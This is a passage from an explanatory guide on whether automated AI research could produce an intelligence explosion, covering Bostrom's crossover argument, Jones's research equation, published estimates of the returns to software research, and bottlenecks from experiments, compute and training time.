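Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Improvement speeds up only if optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance. System B, in the earlier example, designed AI four times as fast as its makers, so progress sped up only if the next job was less than four times as hard.

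Bostrom expects optimisation power to climb especially fast after a point he calls "crossover", when the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from people's work on it. Crossover is only partly an absolute threshold, because it depends on how much work people do. If half the engineers left, a system could pass crossover without having improved. Passing it doesn't guarantee acceleration, since recalcitrance might rise faster than optimisation power. The guide's reconstruction of Bostrom's argument therefore includes the assumption that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.

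Bostrom expects low recalcitrance partly because a clever AI could quickly read the whole internet and its owners could buy more hardware. A commenter on the guide objects that developers will probably have taken both steps on the way to human-level AI. Developers already train language models on much of the internet, which supports the first part of the objection.

The guide also uses Google as an example. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvements about 1.0005 times as fast. A search engine finds documents far faster than any librarian could, but this lead over humans contributes almost nothing to the design of the next search engine. Google would reach crossover only if its products did nearly everything that its employees' work depends on. Bostrom's chapter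 doesn't say how close to crossover a human-level AI would be, and another comment under the guide says his case for a fast takeoff is insufficient without such a figure.

### Whom would the machine have to surpass?

In Bostrom's illustration, a system first passes human level, then crossover, and later the level at which it is as capable as all of human civilisation. These are very different comparisons. Writers have proposed several numbers for a machine's lead over humans, but such a number means little unless they specify which humans the machine is compared with.

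Suppose 10,000 people work on improving AI, and one machine does as much useful work as 100 of them. The machine far surpasses any individual and does twice the work of a team of 50, but it speeds up the field by only about 1%. It would have to become 100 times as productive to match the whole field. Good's comparison with individuals is the easiest of these tests to pass. A team is harder to beat partly because its members know different things, so a machine might need to be several kinds of expert at once to outdo each member at their own speciality.

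Yudkowsky describes a view, which he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, that the baseline that matters is the whole field. On this view, no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, because it would work alongside an economy of more than seven billion people. AI would therefore speed up growth gradually, in what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence combustion". Hanson himself forecasts that the world economy would come to double in between a month and a year, which is fast but still slower than an intelligence explosion.

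Copying weakens this argument. If the machine's owner can afford to run a hundred copies, and they don't interfere with each other, together they match the field of 10,000. The value of a lead over individual designers therefore depends on how much a copy costs to run. A machine that beats every human designer but costs as much to run as a thousand of them would hardly affect the loop.

The human baseline also changes as people use AI, because engineers with AI tools are harder to beat than engineers without them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions AI systems that have designed a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, helped to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve AI.

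Suppose AI systems double in design ability every year, so that successive systems are 2, 4 and 8 times as good as an unaided engineer. Their lead over unaided engineers keeps growing, but this comparison becomes less relevant as engineers stop working without AI. Engineers who use the previous year's system can do at least as well as that system, so the new one is never more than twice as good as they are. A system can't outperform engineers who use that same system sensibly, because they could always let it do the whole job. It can only match them, which happens when they have nothing left to add.

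### What relative thresholds are good for

Researchers can test a relative threshold before the loop is running by giving an AI system and human engineers the same design task. They can't measure k this way, because they would need to see a gain and then the further gain it produced, and by then the loop would have run at least twice.

Relative thresholds also mark the point at which the loop can run without people. While humans still do part of the research, the amount of work they do doesn't grow just because the AI has improved. Once an AI system can do that part as well and as cheaply as they can, any gain in efficiency also increases how much of it gets done. This raises k, though not necessarily above 1. The system has to equal the people it replaces at every essential part of the work, but it doesn't have to far surpass them. A huge lead in some parts won't compensate for a part that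 only people can do.

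## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

An automated research loop speeds up when each gain in software adds more to the AI workforce than to the difficulty of the next gain. Economists have studied the same balance between effort and difficulty in human research. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how productivity grows across an economy.

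### Jones's equation

In Jones's model, the speed at which a technology improves depends on how much research people do and on how advanced the technology already is:

Rate of improvement = δ × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

R is research effort, A is the level of the technology, and δ is a constant. For AI software, A usually stands for efficiency, which determines how many copies of a system the same chips can run.

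The exponent λ (lambda) is lower when researchers working at the same time waste more effort duplicating each other's work or coordinating. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind, which suggests a λ well below 1.

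The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A takes 2<sup>β</sup> times as long as the one before. If β is 0, every doubling takes the same time, as the economist Paul Romer assumed in 1990. If β is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

When β is above 0, a fixed research staff makes slower and slower proportional progress. Jones argued that real economies had grown steadily because the number of researchers had kept growing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that his equation, which makes rapid growth difficult, can still produce an explosion once AI does the research, because better technology then directly increases the number of researchers.

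### Why the lead drops out

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips. Let C be the company's computing power, so that it can run C × A AI workers. Let q be each worker's lead over a human researcher, so that q = 100 means that one AI worker does as much useful research as 100 people. Total research effort is then q × C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

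Rate of improvement = δ × (qC)<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

To see whether progress accelerates, divide by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

Growth rate of A = δ × (qC)<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

If λ is greater than β, A's growth rate rises as A rises. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls, and if they are equal, it stays constant. The lead q multiplies the growth rate by q<sup>λ</sup> at every level of A, but it doesn't affect whether that rate rises or falls.

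Comparing two doublings in a row shows why. With λ = 1 and β = 1.25, the second doubling needs 2<sup>1.25</sup>, or about 2.38, times as much research as the first. But the first doubling has given the company twice as many AI workers, so the second takes 2.38/2, or 1.19, times as long. If every worker were a hundred times as good as a human, the company would finish both doublings a hundred times as fast, but the second would still take 1.19 times as long as the first.

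Researchers usually write the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the example r is 0.8, so doubling all the research ever done on the software makes it 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74, times as efficient. The company then has 1.74 times as many workers, but the next doubling of cumulative research needs twice as much work as the last one took.

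In this model, then, q is a relative threshold and r is an absolute one, and only r decides whether the loop keeps accelerating.

### A hundredfold lead in a fading loop

How fast a loop can go is a separate question from whether it fades. Suppose again that λ = 1 and r = 0.8, and that the first doubling takes 12 months when AI workers are exactly as good as people. The table compares this loop with the same loop at q = 100, and with a loop that has no lead but has r = 1.25.

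| | r = 0.8, no lead | r = 0.8, hundredfold lead | r = 1.25, no lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 12 months | 3.7 days | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 4.8 years | 17 days | 3.4 months |
| First ten doublings together | 24.6 years | 3 months | 5.8 years |
| Twentieth doubling | 26.9 years | 98 days | 26 days |
| First thirty doublings together | 951 years | 9.5 years | 7.6 years |

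With the hundredfold lead, software becomes 1,024 times as efficient in about three months. Anyone watching would probably call this an intelligence explosion. But each doubling still takes 19% longer than the one before, just as it does without the lead. After 27 doublings, which take more than five years, the next one takes over a year, longer than the first doubling would have taken without the lead.

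The loop with an r of 1.25 speeds up instead, with each doubling taking 13% less time than the last. But it starts slowly, so it doesn't overtake the loop with the hundredfold lead until the 29th doubling. According to the equation, it would double infinitely many times within 7.7 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expects such a model to stop matching reality before then, though it could fit well over a very large range of capabilities.

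A long enough burst might also reach the limits of software efficiency before fading makes much difference. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that, when AI first automates all AI research, training efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten. The fading loop's software becomes 134 million times as efficient by the time the loop loses its hundredfold speed advantage. That gain is about eight powers of ten, which is within the estimated range. So a large lead could have dramatic consequences even where r is below 1.

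However, this depends on λ. With λ at 0.6, the value Forethought uses to account for duplicated effort, a hundredfold lead multiplies the pace by only 100<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 16. The first ten doublings then take about a year instead of three months. The kind of lead also matters, because Forethought applies λ to the number of researchers but not to their speed. A researcher who thinks faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work.

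### When a lead would change the outcome

The lead cancels out because q stays the same from one doubling to the next. If AI systems become better researchers as well as more numerous, q grows and strengthens the loop. In the example with r = 0.8, the workforce falls behind by 19% at each doubling. If q also rose by 19% every time A doubled, every doubling would take the same amount of time. If q rose by 30%, each doubling would take about 9% less time than the last, so progress would accelerate.

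As in Chalmers's sequence of machines, the outcome depends on whether the gains continue, not on whether q starts at 1 or at 100. But here the growth doesn't all have to come from the AI's better designs, because more efficient software also adds workers.

The derivation also assumes that β is the same for machines as for people. That would be true if, as Thorstad argues, the growing difficulty of research comes from the problems rather than from whoever works on them. But a much better designer might see a class of improvements that people would never find. If such a designer found each new idea only slightly harder than the last, β would be lower and r higher than we would estimate from any record of human research. With λ = 1, lowering β from 1.25 to 0.95 would turn a fading loop into an accelerating one.

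A single brilliant discovery would not by itself make later progress accelerate. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers introduced methods based on neural networks. A discovery like that raises A at once. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how hard the next discoveries are, and one jump is little evidence about that.

Jones's equation also treats quality as interchangeable with quantity, since a thousand workers with a q of 1 count for as much as one worker with a q of 1,000. Tadepalli objects that, if this were right, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Chan and colleagues similarly allow that it may be impossible to replace one genius with any number of mediocre researchers. If some essential ideas are beyond any number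 of human-level researchers, whether the loop continues could depend on AI's lead over humans. The equation can't represent this case, because the effect of quality can't be captured by multiplying the workforce by q.

### Estimating r from human research

Nobody can yet observe a fully automated loop, but the record of human research contains some evidence about r. If research effort in a field grows at a steady rate for long enough, Jones's equation implies that the technology's growth rate will settle at r times that rate. For example, if the number of researchers in a field doubles every three years and software efficiency doubles 1.4 times in the same period, r is 1.4. Erdil and colleagues call this way of estimating r the naive method. They also fit the equation to data statistically, allowing for random fluctuations. Where there isn't much data, they use Bayesian methods, which combine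 the data with prior assumptions.

Their estimate for computer chess is 0.83, based on how much less computing Stockfish needed to play equally well as it improved between 2013 and 2024. Chess suits this kind of estimate because players' ratings give a detailed record of progress. If AI research were like chess programming, a fully automated loop would, on this estimate, fade at about the rate in the example.

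The research effort behind chess programs is harder to measure than their strength. One could count only the people who work on the best chess engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower group often grows faster because it starts from a smaller base, and faster growth in effort lowers the estimate of r. Counting people also leaves out growth in the computing power they use for experiments. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference, so the data are a poor basis for estimating the returns to effort.

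In contrast, Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that r is probably above 1. They compare the rate of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers, and find that software has probably improved faster. They also find plausible ways around two obstacles, the limited supply of computing power and the months it takes to train a new system.

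Forethought's later paper builds on theirs and arrives at an r of 1.2. It starts from computer vision, which has the best data, and adjusts the figure for ways in which a fully automated loop would be different:

| Step | r after this step |
| --- | --- |
| Doublings of training efficiency in computer vision for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable researchers (× 2) | 2.8 |
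| Systems also improve after their main training, for example through fine-tuning and prompting (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scale of hardware to exploit (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen in the years before full automation (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The range of 0.4 to 3.6 is simply the final figure divided and multiplied by three. Forethought spreads probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 60% of the probability above 1. The 60% chance of acceleration therefore depends on both the computer vision data and a judgement about how wide the range should be.

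The step that doubles r assumes that AI workers' quality doubles whenever their training efficiency does. It rests on small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without this step, the other adjustments would take r to about 0.6 and the loop would fade, so the case for acceleration relies on AI researchers getting better as well as more numerous.

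Forethought checks this with an alternative estimate that counts only savings in the cost of running AI systems, and gets an r of between 1 and 2. But that estimate leaves out the last three steps in the table, all of which lower r. If those steps reduced the alternative estimate by the same proportions as in the table, it would be between 0.3 and 0.6, so the check provides less support than it seems to.

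### Papers, people and computing power

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers to measure research effort. Its central estimates are 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Chan and colleagues give 90% intervals for these two fields and for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. The interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above 1. The other two run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71.

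Taken at face value, these figures support acceleration, especially for language models. But counting only papers on language models leaves out relevant research in other fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses connections that skip over parts of the network, an idea that drew heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill could have added all computer vision papers to the count, but many of them have nothing to do with language models.

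They also measure research inputs without relying on papers, by combining OpenAI's staff with its computing power from 2022 to 2025. They put annual growth, as continuous rates, at 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for spending on computing, and give computing about two-thirds of the weight. Research inputs then grew at about 1.15, while software efficiency grew at about 1.1. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives an r of about 0.96. That is half the estimate from papers, and it falls below the threshold instead of above it.

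This measure leaves out everyone outside OpenAI, including the academics whose ideas OpenAI uses. Ho and Whitfill think including universities would probably raise r, because university staff and computing power have grown more slowly than OpenAI's. If effort grew more slowly but software progress was the same, each doubling of effort must have achieved more.

For output, Ho and Whitfill have only an average rate of software progress, so they must assume the rate was constant. They suspect that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering.

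Rising computing power also makes r hard to estimate. Chan and colleagues note that some improvements, including the transformer, bring large gains only in systems trained with a lot of computing power. Past progress counted as better software may therefore have depended on bigger computers, in which case r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a system's main training, and counting these could make r higher.

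Ho and Whitfill calculate that if the loop also needs more chips for experiments, all their estimates should fall by a factor of three, to below 1. It is disputed whether AI researchers could manage without the extra chips. Whitfill and Wu get opposite answers from two versions of their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Tadepalli's more recent estimate for efficiency alone is 1.07, almost exactly at the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both sufficient returns on efficiency and AI taking over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Both conditions are met in 49% of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

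All these estimates extrapolate a long way. Jones designed his equation for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year, while an automated workforce might grow a thousandfold within a few years. The equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill note that, with enough researchers, the equation would allow unlimited software progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

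### What the estimates imply

Forethought turns its estimates into a forecast by simulating a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but Forethought expects software progress to speed up at first by a factor of only 2 to 32, with a median of 8. A simple economic model gives 15 rather than 900, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and the supply of chips for experiments stays the same. Surveys of AI researchers imply factors of 10 to 28. Forethought chooses a lower median partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

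The simulations give a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, will take less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years of progress will. A year of progress here includes the recent gains from more computing power as well as those from better software. Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of all AI progress, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

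A burst would be enough for the three-year forecast. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that pace, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress. Forethought similarly explains that a large initial speed-up is likely, and that r is probably high enough to stop progress from slowing down again before three years' worth has been made. The ten-year forecast depends much more on r, which must stay favourable until software is close to its limits, and those limits must be more than ten orders of magnitude away.

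The median simulation accelerates very little. Forethought's median value for how strongly extra labour affects the pace is 0.3, which accounts for both duplicated effort and the limited supply of chips and replaces λ in the doubling formula. With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. Forethought also assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. An r that starts at 1.2 therefore drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and for the rest of the way each doubling takes longer than the last.

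Forethought has little confidence in its exact numbers and describes how far software is from its limits as a massive uncertainty. The value it chose for r near those limits could be too high or too low. Returns might worsen much earlier if further improvements need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software has almost reached its limits.

Chan and colleagues forecast a much stronger acceleration from a similar r. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates over the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and so an r of about 1.39. They start at today's pace, with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, and give AI researchers no initial speed advantage. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. They assume that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

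Most of the difference from Forethought's median comes from λ. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but how quickly depends on the gap between λ and β, which for a given r is proportional to λ. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, as if researchers made each other more productive and never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill themselves call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but hope the ratio is still roughly right.

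That hope is more useful for predicting whether progress will accelerate than when. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17. With Forethought's 0.3 in place of λ, this takes about six years.

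## What if design is only part of the work?

Jones's equation treats research as a single activity, so an AI system with a hundredfold lead over people is assumed to have that lead in everything research requires. But designing a better AI system is only part of producing one. Someone also has to decide what to work on, run experiments on a limited number of chips, train the new system for months and test it. If the improvement is in hardware, a factory has to make the new hardware. A machine could far surpass every human at design and still be unable to do some of this work or speed it up.

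Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from the Charles Jones of the equation, finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. AI can be far more productive than human designers at design and still perform only a small share of the field's tasks.

### The tasks left for people

Tadepalli builds his model around this distinction. He starts from his objection that, in Jones's equation, enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford. To avoid this, he splits research into many tasks:

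1. A company has a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips for running AI workers.
2. AI can do some share of the research tasks, the automated share, and can't do the others at all. People can do any of them.
3. On an automated task, AI labour adds to human labour. On any other task only human labour counts, however many AI workers the company has.
4. Research output depends on all the tasks together. A number σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. At 0 it can't make up for it at all, so the most neglected task determines the output.
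5. The company divides its staff and chips among the tasks in whatever way produces the most research.

The third step stops novices from replacing Radford, because a million copies of a system can't do a task that one copy can't do. The old assumption still applies within an automated task, where an AI that does the task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost. Tadepalli admits this, but finds it easier to accept for a single task than for all of AI research.

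If AI labour on the automated tasks became unlimited, research output would still have a ceiling:

Highest possible output = human labour × (1 − automated share)<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>

If an AI system can do half of the tasks and σ is 0, the ceiling is twice what the staff could produce alone. The staff can move to the half that AI can't do, which doubles the human work on each of those tasks, but extra automated work adds nothing further. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, from an economic model of automation by the research institute Epoch AI. The ceiling is then about 5.9 times the staff's own output, because abundant automated work partly makes up for the shortage of human work.

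The next table applies Tadepalli's formulas to finite amounts of AI labour, with σ at 0.61. The staff's output without AI is 1.

| Automated share | AI supplies 10 times the staff's labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

The model treats more AI copies and better ones alike, as more AI labour. With half the tasks automated, increasing AI labour from 100 to 1,000 times the staff's adds only about 6% to output. Keeping it at 100 times and raising the automated share to 90% multiplies output by 12. A large lead over people becomes valuable only when very little is left for them to do. At 99% automation, another tenfold increase in AI labour produces nearly a tenfold increase in research.

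The column for 1,000 times is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. If those AI workers could do only half of the tasks, the company's effective research effort would be about six times as large. Progress would speed up by less than that if researchers duplicate each other's work.

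The ceiling depends heavily on σ, which nobody has estimated for AI research. Tadepalli's range for σ is 0 to 0.83, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 59 times the staff's output if half the tasks are automated.

### Two rates of improvement

The ceiling rises as AI learns to do more tasks, so a low ceiling today doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. In Tadepalli's model, the outcome depends on two rates of return, and a software intelligence explosion requires both to be above 1:

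- Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. This is the returns to research (r), applied to the cost of running AI systems on tasks they can already do.
- Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles.

If the efficiency returns alone are high enough, AI labour becomes plentiful, but the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If the capability returns alone are high enough, the company spreads the same AI labour over more and more tasks. The number of AI researchers then stays fixed while the problems get steadily harder, so progress slows as it would with a fixed human staff.

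In this model, a machine that gets better at designing things it could already design improves only its efficiency and does not raise the ceiling. The same is true of a machine that goes from matching the best human at a task to being a thousand times better.

Tadepalli gets his central estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency returns by dividing the yearly growth of efficiency, 0.92 as a continuous rate, by the growth of research staff at leading laboratories, 0.86. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half of the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 for how fast the computing power needed for a given score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. The other half is split equally among three estimates from training, of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The 0.09 estimate includes only improvements that help small systems as much as large ones. Using only the highest of the four estimates would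 give returns of about 1.4, and using only the lowest would give about 0.1.

His central estimate of the capability returns is 3.45, well above the threshold, which means that doubling cumulative research raises the ceiling about elevenfold. Since no public list shows which AI research tasks are automated, he infers the trend in automation from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can do. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. He then estimates how working hours are split between shorter and longer tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

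That conclusion depends heavily on a few long tasks. Tadepalli fits his distribution to just the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took skilled people more than four hours. If he had fitted it to all the tasks longer than one hour, the capability returns would be about 1.4. If σ were 0 instead of 0.61, they would be about 1.3. With both changes, they would be about 0.5, which is low enough to prevent an explosion.

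He also assumes that a system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. This ignores tasks that are short but hard. An experienced researcher may need only a few minutes to decide which of five projects to drop, but a system that can write software for a week without help might still decide badly.

To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from his ranges. Both returns are above 1 in 49% of them, only the capability returns in 37%, only the efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%. He says that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, so other reasonable ranges would give a different percentage, and the data are noisy and describe past AI development rather than the present. A more robust result is that the efficiency returns are lower than the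 capability returns in 80% of simulations. If he is right, a better designer could help with the condition that is harder to meet.

The model omits superhuman research judgement. It would treat an AI system that chose research directions better than any human as only a cheaper supplier of ordinary choices. Tadepalli acknowledges that this excludes an explosion driven by superhuman "research taste", which other forecasts emphasise. Good had something close to such an explosion in mind, so the model's ceiling can't refute him. The model also never reaches full automation, since people always keep some tasks, and Tadepalli says that studying a fully automated laboratory would need a different model.

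### Chips for experiments

Even an AI that could do every research task would need to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between computing power for running AI researchers, for experiments and for training the finished system, any of which could run short. Tadepalli's model includes only the first, and he calls experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks he left out.

People disagree about how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Such researchers could design experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models first and run only the most promising ones at full size. Sceptics reply that researchers must eventually test ideas at scale, and that thinking can't replace the results. Whitfill and Wu express the point in dispute as a single number, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. It resembles Tadepalli's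 σ but applies to labour and chips instead of pairs of tasks.

If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace chips, and the loop accelerates if r is also above 1, the usual condition. If the elasticity is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort, even with infinitely many AI researchers. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed staff of humans could set off an explosion without any AI researchers.

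They estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, chips became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, the one can probably replace the other. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the answer depends on what the companies were buying:

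| What research needs besides labour | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | 2.58 | Labour can largely replace it |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Labour can't replace them |

An elasticity below zero is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

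The results differ because the largest models grew so quickly. A unit of computing power became cheaper, but the price of an experiment near the size of the largest model rose faster than wages. Even so, the share of research spending that went to wages fell. If companies could have replaced these experiments with staff, that share would have risen.

Suppose labour and chips start with equal weight in a company's research, and AI multiplies the research labour by 100. With the same chips, research effort grows about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but doesn't grow at all if it is zero. On the second estimate, a far better designer would have many excellent ideas waiting to be tested, but no way to test them faster.

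Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was a third of its training computing, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so they say the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research.

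The first estimate is less stable than they suggest. They report that every check gives qualitatively similar results, but when they calculate the price of computing power differently, the estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the threshold of 1, although close enough that the difference may be noise. With an elasticity of 0.89, the company in the example would get about seven times as much research effort from its hundredfold increase in labour, and no increase in labour, however large, could multiply its research effort by more than a few hundred.

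A much better designer could also reduce how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can predict the behaviour of a full-sized system from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments on the chips that one full-sized experiment would have needed. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their second version, but they hold it constant, so it has no effect on whether an explosion occurs. A one-time reduction in the necessary size, however large, would produce a burst of progress. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of AI would have to need smaller experiments than the last.

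More efficient software doesn't have the same effect. Each experiment needs less compute, but the company also trains its largest model with the same improvements, which raises the standard an experiment has to match. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude that only more data can settle the question.

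### How long one round takes

A company with enough chips would still have to wait for its experiments and training runs to finish. Suppose one round of improvement takes a year, with six months of design, three of training and three of testing. An AI that designs a hundred times as fast as people cuts the design time to about two days. The round then takes just over six months, so the company improves its systems almost twice as fast. An AI that designs a thousand times as fast as people would save less than two more days.

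Three months is a realistic figure for training, since Chan and colleagues report that runs can now take that long or longer. They mention that developers can shorten the wait by improving a model after its main training instead of starting again, or by using more efficient training methods to reach a given level of ability sooner. It is unclear how far either can go. Whitfill and Wu note that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. That would save about a day on a three-month run.

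Developers also have to choose how to use such gains. If a new method halves the computing power needed for training, they can shorten the round by training the same model in half the time, or get a larger improvement from the round by training a better model in the usual time. They can't get both benefits in full from the same saving.

The philosopher Toby Ord examines the effect of these delays in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Most recent growth models treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped produce the next. Under that assumption, the loop with an r of 1.25 could double infinitely many times within 7.7 years. Ord treats improvement as a series of separate rounds, each with its own generation time.

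A curve with a vertical asymptote passes every finite level before a fixed date. Ord proves that a loop made of separate rounds can do this only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times get shorter so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
- The gains add up without limit. They don't have to grow from one round to the next, and can even shrink, provided that their total eventually passes any given level.

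If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability at that date is also finite, however much each machine improves on the one before. Doing better on one condition doesn't make up for failing the other.

The Zeno condition has a sharp boundary. Suppose the first round takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month and so on. The total time grows without limit, but so slowly that a million rounds take only about 14 months. If the nth round instead takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> months, infinitely many rounds fit into about eight years and five months. The two loops would look almost the same over the first million rounds.

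This boundary hardly matters in practice, because the first loop would get through about 10<sup>43</sup> rounds in the same eight years and five months. Any real process would hit a minimum generation time long before then. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, since each kind of improvement seems to need some time that nobody can remove.

A minimum generation time doesn't guarantee slow progress. If every round took three months but the gains were twofold, fourfold, 16-fold and 256-fold, a system would improve more than 30,000-fold in the first year, and far more in the second. Ord calls this growth super-exponential but not singular, meaning that its rate keeps rising without reaching a vertical asymptote. Most economic models leave out this possibility because any faster-than-exponential growth in them reaches an asymptote, but it is the normal case in Ord's model.

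But there would need to be a reason for the gains per round to keep multiplying like this. Ord finds it plausible that each round would instead improve a system by about the same proportion. An intelligence explosion would then have several phases. At first, people do all the research, and progress is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, the systems approach some limit and progress levels off.

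For example, suppose each round makes a system 50% better. The first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The rounds reach that minimum after about four and a half years, when the system is roughly 130 times as good as at the start. Progress then stops accelerating, and the system improves by another factor of 130 every year. After five years it is about 650 times as good as at the start, whereas without the minimum its improvement would have become infinite at exactly that point.

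In this example, a large lead at design would shorten the accelerating phase but would not by itself change the final pace, which depends on how quickly a company can train and test. A sufficiently good designer might also lower the minimum time for training and testing, by inventing faster training methods or ways to predict test results. But it would have to keep lowering that minimum for the acceleration to continue.

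Ord warns that even a steady speedup could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and no faster, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

Waiting for data could also slow a loop. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks. AI research partly suits this method, because an AI system can change some code, run it and see whether it works better. In biology, learning may depend on slower and more expensive physical experiments, so a machine that surpassed everyone at designing AI could improve much faster at some subjects than at others.

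### Linking software to hardware

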